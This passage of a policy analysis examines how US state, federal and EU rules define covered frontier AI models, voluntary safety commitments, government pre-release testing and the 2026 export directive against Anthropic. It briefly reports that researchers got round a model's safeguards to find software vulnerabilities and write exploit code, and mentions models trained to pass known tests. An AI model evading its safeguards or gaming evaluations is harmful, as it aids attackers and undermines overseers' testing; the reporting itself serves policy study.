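California added the revenue test while SB 53 was in the legislature. An Assembly committee first set it at $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. The test includes affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot get under the threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. According to a later Assembly analysis, a developer that meets only the compute test must still publish a high-level transparency report.

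### How many models each cutoff covers

Using Epoch AI's data, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. By this count, the EU's stricter duties would cover about eighteen models, and the main duties in the state laws would apply to only two companies.

The count was probably too low even then. Epoch AI's own list, from about mid-2025, already included 33 models at or above 10^25, plus 22 that might be. Its estimates also differ from those of CSIS for particular models. It lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the state threshold, and gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which CSIS did not include. The choice of estimate can therefore determine whether a company appears to be covered at all.

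These disagreements arise because many developers do not disclose their training compute. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. When it lacks details of the training, it often estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, GPT-4.5's actual training compute could be as high as 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

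A regulator can avoid guessing at training compute by requiring developers to report it. But outsiders still couldn't check the figure, so training compute does poorly on California's criterion of external verification unless developers publish their numbers or let someone inspect their records.

| Cutoff | Published counts | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 (Epoch AI, May 2025) | n/a |
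| 10^25 FLOP | About 18 (CSIS, May 2026); 33, plus 22 uncertain (Epoch AI, about mid-2025) | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 (CSIS, May 2026) | About 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80; 235 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 |

The forecast for 10^25 comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Those for 10^26 come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which includes only notable models and does not count modified versions separately. A law that treated every version as a new model would cover many more models than Epoch AI forecasts.

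Recent evidence fits the forecast of about 30 better than the count of three. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, ten times the state threshold. Training runs at the state threshold have also become easier to afford. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million in 2024, while Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for just the third quarter of 2026 came close to $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact current count, but the state laws very likely now cover most leading American developers.

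### Why training compute becomes a worse guide

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for ability, and ability as a proxy for risk. Compute becomes a less reliable proxy as researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in just over two years. A developer could then reach it without crossing even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

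The actual rate is disputed. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the compute needed to match an existing AI ability falls sixtyfold each year, though commenters disputed that estimate. If the post is right, the drop from 10^26 to 10^25 would take less than seven months.

Prices are easier to measure. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 a year. For example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

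This fall is in the price of running a model, not the compute needed to train it, so a regulator should not simply divide a training-compute threshold by 13 every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year and attributes it to economic forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms. Running costs can also fall while training compute stays the same. A model with 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens takes the same 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train as the model in the earlier example, but costs about half as much to run because it has half as many parameters.

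The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A model that fits on such a card could have 30 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a quarter of the EU threshold and a thirty-seventh of the state one. A law with a fixed compute threshold can therefore cover the first model with a dangerous ability and miss a small one that has the same ability a year later.

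Developers can make a small model more capable through *distillation*, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable model released in January 2025. The legislature later removed the clause. CSIS points out that it would have missed models that became small and powerful through some other technique. Defining models by technique also invites disputes about which ones qualify. CSIS calls R1 a distilled model, while Epoch AI describes it as the result of further training on DeepSeek-V3.

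Reasoning models also do better on many tasks the more one spends on running them, as a speaker explains in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's training compute, but not the compute used to answer questions. Two customers can therefore get quite different performance from the same model, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

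A model can also be dangerous without being generally capable. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. Biology is the clearest example. Epoch AI searched for publicly disclosed biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so neither the EU's higher threshold nor the state one would have covered a specialised biology model. The 2023 executive order addressed this by setting the threshold for biology models a thousand times lower than its general one. At 2024 prices, a training run at that threshold would have cost a little over $100,000, so the order could have reached university laboratories as well as companies.

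Some dangerous models stay below a threshold, while a growing number of ordinary ones cross it as compute gets cheaper. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep". In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 on similar grounds. He pointed out that it was about one-hundredth of the compute used for the leading models and, like a16z, argued that compliance costs favour large companies.

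Sacks's objection is stronger for expensive duties than for a short report. Also, some developers at this level are not small. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and comments from Anthropic suggest that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. But the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP will keep falling, so his objection will get stronger if the threshold stays fixed.

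American export controls on supercomputers had the same problem. In the 1990s, the government defined a supercomputer by how many theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Raising a compute threshold for AI would likewise remove ordinary models from a law's scope, but the law would still miss efficient models that fall below the threshold.

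### Alternatives to training compute

| Basis for coverage | What it misses | What it wrongly includes | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Efficient, distilled and specialised models | Large models that are inefficient or out of date | Stop training just below the threshold |
| Capability tests | Abilities that testers did not look for or draw out | Capable models that pose little risk in practice | Test badly |
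| Company revenue | Well-funded companies with few sales | Rich companies without dangerous models, if used alone | Delay sales |
| Spending on compute | Cheap models | Wasteful developers | Choose a favourable accounting method |
| Number of users | Models used only inside a company | Popular but harmless products | Keep the model internal |
| Official designation | Models that officials know little about | Models that officials misjudge | Withhold information |

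Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, and better training methods do not make them obsolete. But their results arrive too late for duties that begin before or during training. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 tried to combine compute and capability criteria by covering models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and models that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. The second criterion would have covered models that reached that performance with less compute, but developers and regulators could have argued for a long time about what was reasonable to expect.

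The final version dropped this test and required a training cost above $100 million as well as 10^26 FLOP. The performance test had widened the law's scope because a model needed to meet only one of the two tests, but the cost test narrowed it because a model had to meet both. A fixed cost test also excludes increasingly large models as compute gets cheaper. If $100 million buys 10^26 FLOP at first and the price of compute then falls by three quarters, the same money buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The law would then no longer cover models between those two figures, even though they would be as capable as before.

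Revenue tests are easy to apply because a company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A startup can raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model before it has sold anything. A company that gives its models away may also have little revenue.

Michigan's bill uses spending instead. Its $5 million test is low enough to cover a cheap model, while its $100 million test excludes developers that do little other AI work. A full year's spending also includes the experiments that lead up to a successful model, which a threshold for a single training run would miss. DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $6 million on R1, but CSIS notes that the total cost of developing it seems to have been much higher.

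Another proposal is that a law could cover models that regulators do not yet understand, much as US chemicals law treats any substance missing from an official list as new. Models would leave the category once regulators became familiar with them, but somebody would still have to decide which models were unfamiliar, probably from their compute or test results.

### Designation and combined tests

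Designation lets officials add a particular model when a general test has missed it. The European Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things. An earlier draft of SB 53 gave California's attorney general a much weaker role. The attorney general could report that smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk, but could not bring them under the law until the legislature agreed.

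The European approach is faster, but companies are less certain whether the law will cover them, and officials could use the power unfairly. The law can reduce both problems by listing the grounds for designation and letting companies appeal. Finding the models is a harder problem, because officials are unlikely to designate a model they have never heard of, and they usually learn what a model can do only after its release. If the developer has already published the weights, designation comes too late to control who has them.

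Four imaginary developers show how the existing laws differ in practice:

- A large company trains a model with 10^27 FLOP. The EU, California and New York all apply their main duties.
- A startup with no revenue trains one with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU applies its stricter duties, but California requires only the basic report.
- A small company distils a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that is very good at cyberattacks. The state laws do not apply, and the EU's stricter duties apply only if the Commission designates it.
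- A laboratory trains a specialised biology model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The state laws do not apply. The EU's rules probably don't either, because even designation is limited to general-purpose models.

No single threshold would treat all four sensibly. One low enough to include the biology model would also cover hundreds of harmless general-purpose models. Governments can do better by matching the threshold to the cost of the duty. A low compute threshold is reasonable for a brief notice to the regulator, because the notice costs little and lets officials know which models exist. Expensive duties can start at a higher threshold, and duties that a small company could not afford can also have a revenue test.

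Low revenue should not exempt a developer from basic security or incident reporting, since a theft or accident at a startup can do as much harm as one at a large company. Regulators can use designation to cover general-purpose models that turn out to be more dangerous than expected from their compute. Specialised biology models need their own definition and a lower compute threshold, as in the 2023 US executive order, with duties light enough for a university laboratory to meet.

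## Guidance and agreements without legal force

Governments have published principles for frontier AI, collected pledges at international summits and signed agreements that let officials test models before release. Companies can legally decline to join these arrangements, so the arrangements do not have to define which companies they cover, as a law would. Most of the leading developers have joined at least some of them.

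### Why companies follow measures they could ignore

A public promise gives customers, journalists and employees a standard by which to judge a company, so breaking it can damage the company's reputation. This works only if outsiders can tell whether the company kept the promise. They can easily check whether it published a safety document, but not how thoroughly it tested a model.

As large customers, governments can also favour suppliers that follow their guidance or threaten those that don't cooperate. In February 2026, the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the terms of its military work. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some observers linked this dispute to the government's later action against the company's models.

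Testing agreements give developers help from outside experts, who may recognise a dangerous ability that a developer's own staff would miss. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main point of contact for companies that want their models tested. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can involve evaluators from across the government and test models in classified settings.

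Companies may also hope that good conduct will make stricter laws seem unnecessary, or that legislators will copy existing industry practice. CSIS found that state bills resembling that practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading firms cooperate because a partnership with the government lends them legitimacy and helps them keep out competitors.

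All these incentives are weaker for a developer that is little known, sells nothing to governments or operates abroad.

### Britain's principles for existing regulators

In March 2023, the British government published a white paper with five principles for AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and ways for people to contest decisions and get redress. It asked existing regulators to apply the principles in their own sectors and did not create an AI regulator or a new legal duty.

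The approach had developed over several years. In 2018, a House of Lords committee decided that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence and that existing regulation was sufficient (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). After Brexit, Boris Johnson's government wanted to benefit from looser technology rules than the EU's. In a 2022 policy paper, it told regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than hypothetical ones, to prefer guidance to new burdens, and to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology.

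The government made this choice partly because existing regulators already knew their sectors and partly because it feared that rigid legislation would hold back innovation. It recognised drawbacks, and had warned in its 2021 AI strategy of contradictory approaches in different sectors and overlapping responsibilities. In the white paper, it anticipated that Parliament might later require regulators to take the principles into account.

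Although the principles are voluntary, a regulator can sometimes enforce the same goals through existing law. For example, if a bank uses AI to treat customers unfairly, the financial regulator can act under the Consumer Duty. But a company that trains a dangerous general-purpose model may not yet be selling anything in a regulated sector, and no existing regulator has the job of supervising it. The British approach therefore worked better for familiar harms than for frontier AI.

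ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made this gap more worrying. Britain set up an institute to test advanced models and hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023, but it did not regulate the models' development. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised legislation for the most powerful models but had not delivered it when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. They recommended a flexible regulator that would oversee the most advanced AI development through general principles.

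The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has still produced useful evidence. In April 2026, it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on public sale, so the institute depended on Anthropic for access. The main weakness of relying on developers' goodwill is that a developer with something to hide is the least likely to offer its model for testing.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number of signatories later rose to 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit in February 2025, explaining how it assesses and manages severe risks and at what level a risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

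The companies set these levels themselves, so two of them could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks. CSIS compared the Seoul commitments with six American state bills, the EU code's safety chapter and a proposal from Anthropic, and judged the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal the lightest. The Seoul commitments cover risk assessment, mitigation and publication, as the laws do, but do not protect whistleblowers.

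METR's list of published frameworks included twelve companies in 2025, all of them Seoul signatories. The other eight of the 20 signatories had therefore still not published a framework after the deadline, although this was the easiest promise to check. The twelve included most of the leading American developers, so compliance was better among the companies that mattered most than the total suggests. But many of them already had frameworks or were writing them, and nobody can say how many would have published one without the pledge.

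In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, a signatory, of breaking the commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but had not published details of its safety testing until weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its promises, and no court or agency had authority to decide who was right.

### How Mythos changed American policy

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so they could repair their software before attackers obtained similar tools. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According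 to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

After finding a flaw, an attacker must still write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers were most concerned that Mythos could find flaws, write exploits and combine several exploits into a complete attack.

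The counts of vulnerabilities came from Anthropic and its partners, but outside testers also found a large improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes significant progress on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* draws on about fifteen benchmarks and calls the model a major advance in writing exploits. However, the AI Security Institute found that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

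The Trump administration had opposed regulation of AI development, but these findings led it to consider reviewing models before release. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, as saying that the administration was studying an order under which models with serious security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

On May 5, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had signed similar ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

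Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House planned to sign an order in late May but abruptly postponed it. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that President Trump worried about getting in the way of America's lead over China, and that his administration dropped the idea of mandatory reviews. Officials also reportedly cut the planned review period from 90 days to 30 to satisfy the industry.

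Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) requires agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which they and the government choose together. The order explicitly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

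### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Officials described it to selected companies on August 4. The framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term, according to people who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During a review, the developer would have to restrict its employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it.

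There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train a model to pass, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise the emissions test. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, since knowing who will review its model or how to challenge a mistake doesn't help a company cheat. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, companies that officials did not brief would face a complicated choice about whether to take part.

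The order also makes the threshold for coverage classified. California wants developers to be able to tell easily whether its law applies to them. They can't easily tell whether the federal framework does, although they can ask the government about a particular model. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed unresolved questions such as which models the framework covers.

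### The export control directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same model, but Fable, the public version, had stronger safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either of them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

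The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

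If this account is right, the Amazon report was weak evidence of marginal risk, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in reaching that conclusion. Officials had reason to worry that someone who had found one small gap in the safeguards might find a larger one, and that the model was much better at attacks than rival models. They may have had other evidence, but the government did not publish any, so outsiders cannot judge whether the order was justified.

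On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automatic filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, the case for withdrawing the model looks weaker, though this is the company's summary of the government's view.

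### Why the review was voluntary and the directive was not

The evidence of Mythos's abilities in April was broader than the evidence of a gap in Fable's safeguards in June, yet it led only to a voluntary programme, so better evidence does not explain the difference in legal force. A president needs authority from Congress to require a licence for new AI models. The June 2 order cited no statute that could provide this authority, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly have blocked a mandatory scheme without one. Trump's concern about China also made him reluctant to seek new powers.

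For exports, by contrast, the government already had a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Under its regulations, the department can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, privately telling it that a particular export needs a licence. The department has regularly used these letters to restrict semiconductor sales to China.

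| | Voluntary framework | Export control directive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order, with no statute cited | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations |
| Companies affected | Developers that choose to take part | Anthropic |
| What it involved | Up to 30 days' government access before release to trusted partners | A licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
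| Penalty for refusing | None in the order | Civil and criminal penalties under export law |
| Publication | Order published, detailed framework withheld | Sent privately, then published by Bloomberg |

The directive was binding but may not have been lawful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or source code. The department also restricted foreign nationals of all countries under a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia.

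A business that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued on June 23, a week before the department lifted the controls. Anthropic had obeyed the order immediately, even though its legal grounds were doubtful, because a company that ignores an export order risks prosecution if the order turns out to be lawful.

### Whether a voluntary review can become compulsory

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, although it had wanted a wide release on June 26. The government approved the wider release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls had made the review "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day of the preview. According to Enterprise AI World's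 *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote when Fable returned that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it.

The argument is persuasive about the pressure on developers, but it goes too far in treating the directive as a punishment for refusing to cooperate. Anthropic had worked with the American government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and it still lost access to its market without warning. This makes the episode more troubling for a voluntary programme. A developer might reasonably conclude that it should please officials, but it could also decide to tell them less.

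Informal pressure can achieve much of what a licensing law would, but without protecting the applicant. A licensing law would normally state the grounds for refusal, set a deadline for the decision and let the applicant appeal. OpenAI had none of these protections when it agreed to delay GPT-5.6. Officials applying informal pressure could also treat competitors differently without having to explain why.

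### What voluntary measures can and cannot do

Voluntary measures can start quickly. CAISI announced its new agreements four weeks after Anthropic revealed Mythos, and Trump signed his order four weeks after that. Both steps were much faster than New York could bring its RAISE Act into effect. Officials can also change an agreement when testing methods improve, without asking a legislature. And developers may share more with a partner than with an enforcer. A company that expects a fine has a reason to provide only what the law requires, which might not include a version of its model without safeguards.

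The same flexibility makes these arrangements unreliable. A new administration can change the terms, as CAISI's renegotiation of its 2024 agreements shows, and a company can stop cooperating when its interests change. The developers who most need supervision may never join. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable on the tasks in the Amazon report, but its Chinese developer has no agreement with CAISI, and the White House framework excludes open models.

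Competition makes voluntary restraint even harder. Suppose two developers can each submit a model for a 30-day review. Help from government testers is worth $25 million to each developer. The delay costs a developer $10 million if its rival also waits, and $40 million if the rival releases immediately and takes its customers. A developer that releases while its rival waits gains $10 million.

| Developer's choice | Rival waits | Rival releases |
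|---|---|---|
| Wait for the review | +$15 million | −$15 million |
| Release immediately | +$10 million | $0 |

Each developer does best to wait if it expects the other to wait, so an agreement can work as long as they trust each other. But if releasing before a rival that waits were worth $20 million instead of $10 million, each would do better to release immediately, regardless of what the other did. Both would then earn nothing extra, although each could have gained $15 million if both had waited. A law requiring both to wait would solve this problem, and the developers might welcome it.

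OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 while Fable was still off the market, which made the delay less costly than usual. The directive against Anthropic was probably a stronger motive, though. Voluntary testing is a good way to gather evidence when it requires little of developers and gives them useful help. It is much less dependable when the evidence suggests that a company should postpone a profitable release.

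Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to create a legal power to stop a dangerous model. On the day it received the directive, Anthropic called for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The Center would allow only temporary restrictions and would require disclosure and access to the courts. Either proposal would let a developer in Anthropic's position find out what evidence the government had and challenge it.

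## Turning broad legal duties into specific requirements

A law can bind developers to a safety principle without listing specific safeguards. California and New York require each large developer to write its own safety framework, publish it and follow it. The European Union imposes a general duty to assess and reduce risks, and a code of practice describes one way to meet it. Companies write most of the detail under both systems, which differ mainly in whether an official can reject what the companies write.

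### SB 1047 and the reasons for its veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It also placed duties on companies that supply computing power for training. It forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. This ban was a binding principle, so a company could have followed its safety plan exactly and still broken the law if a court found the remaining risk unreasonable.

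Many people in the technology industry opposed the bill, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He feared that it would give the public "a false sense of security" while a smaller model caused harm. He also wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which seems to mean evidence about how their capabilities are developing. But he did not want to wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that California must adopt safety protocols with clear consequences for bad actors.

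Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's main sponsor, complained that developers now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, according to the trade publication Legal Dive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's own demands. In his view, the bill mainly required a company that spent $100 million on a model to publish and follow safety protocols it chose itself. This summary describes the safety plans fairly but omits the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which would have let a court overrule the company's judgement.

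### The California Report's view of evidence

Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published in June 2025. It takes no position on any particular bill but does argue for what should count as evidence. Medicine can rely on randomized trials because its science is mature, but the science of testing AI is not, so the report also accepts simulations, adversarial testing, theoretical predictions and comparisons with other industries. It points out that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause great harm without watching one explode.

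The nuclear example is easier than the case of AI because physicists can calculate the force of an explosion from well-tested theory, while there is no comparable theory for predicting what the next AI model will be able to do. The report's history of the oil industry is more useful. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such forecasts as uncertain or speculative. Good evidence existed, but the people who needed it did not have it. This is a reason to make AI developers disclose their internal research, whether it is alarming or reassuring.

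Developers' documents also supplied much of the report's newest evidence. In February 2025, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the evidence of such risks had grown since the veto, though they still called it inconclusive. They recommended measures to produce more evidence, including public disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting. Companies were disclosing little at the time. On a transparency index published in 2024, major developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects.

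California therefore had stronger evidence of danger in 2025 than in 2024, but the law it passed was weaker. Evidence alone cannot explain this. The California Assembly analysis of the new bill, SB 53, describes it as narrower than SB 1047, with a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The narrower bill fits the report's recommendations, and it also leaves out most of what the industry had opposed. For example, CSIS notes that the shutdown requirement, one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, does not appear in any of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

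### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, gives the full text. It has four main duties for large developers:

- They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and review it at least once a year.
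- When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models inside the company. The default is every three months, but the developer can specify another reasonable schedule.
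- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased model weights, how it uses outside assessors, and how it decides whether to release a model. But the law only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and doesn't set any thresholds or require particular tests or safeguards.

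California's AI safety law penalizes developers only for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow their own frameworks. According to its opening findings, safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but a developer that follows a poor framework honestly breaks none of the provisions that carry penalties, although an injured person could still sue it under ordinary negligence law. *What is California's AI safety law?*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, therefore overstates the statute when it describes the standard for catastrophic risk as a duty of care that courts can evaluate.

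The law is also limited to very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The law applies the idea of marginal risk by excluding information that people could get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model.

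Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

Two of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 apply equally to SB 53, which still covers models based on the computing power used to train them, regardless of the settings in which people use them. His decision to sign SB 53 is easier to defend given the consequences of covering a harmless model by mistake. The developer's main duty would be to publish and follow a document, which is much less of a burden than facing a law that could block the model's release.

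### How New York's law differs

New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 than the one later enacted. It included a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like the one in SB 1047. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text reduced developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. The legislature's version had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings. The amended law reduced these to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban.

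The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each of the ten topics. This small change in wording could matter because it gives the state better grounds to challenge a vague document.

New York's law is run by an office in the Department of Financial Services, which can adopt regulations and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks directly. Developers must report on internal use every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule, whereas in California they can set their own. Large developers pay for the office, and the department sets each one's share. They cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies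 their owners and contacts, and the office can fine them $1,000 a day for not filing it.

These powers make it easier for New York to add detail as officials learn more, without waiting for the legislature. But the law lists only reporting and publication as examples of what the office might add. A regulation that set a maximum acceptable risk would go well beyond those examples, and a developer would have good reason to challenge it in court.

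### One model's path through a framework

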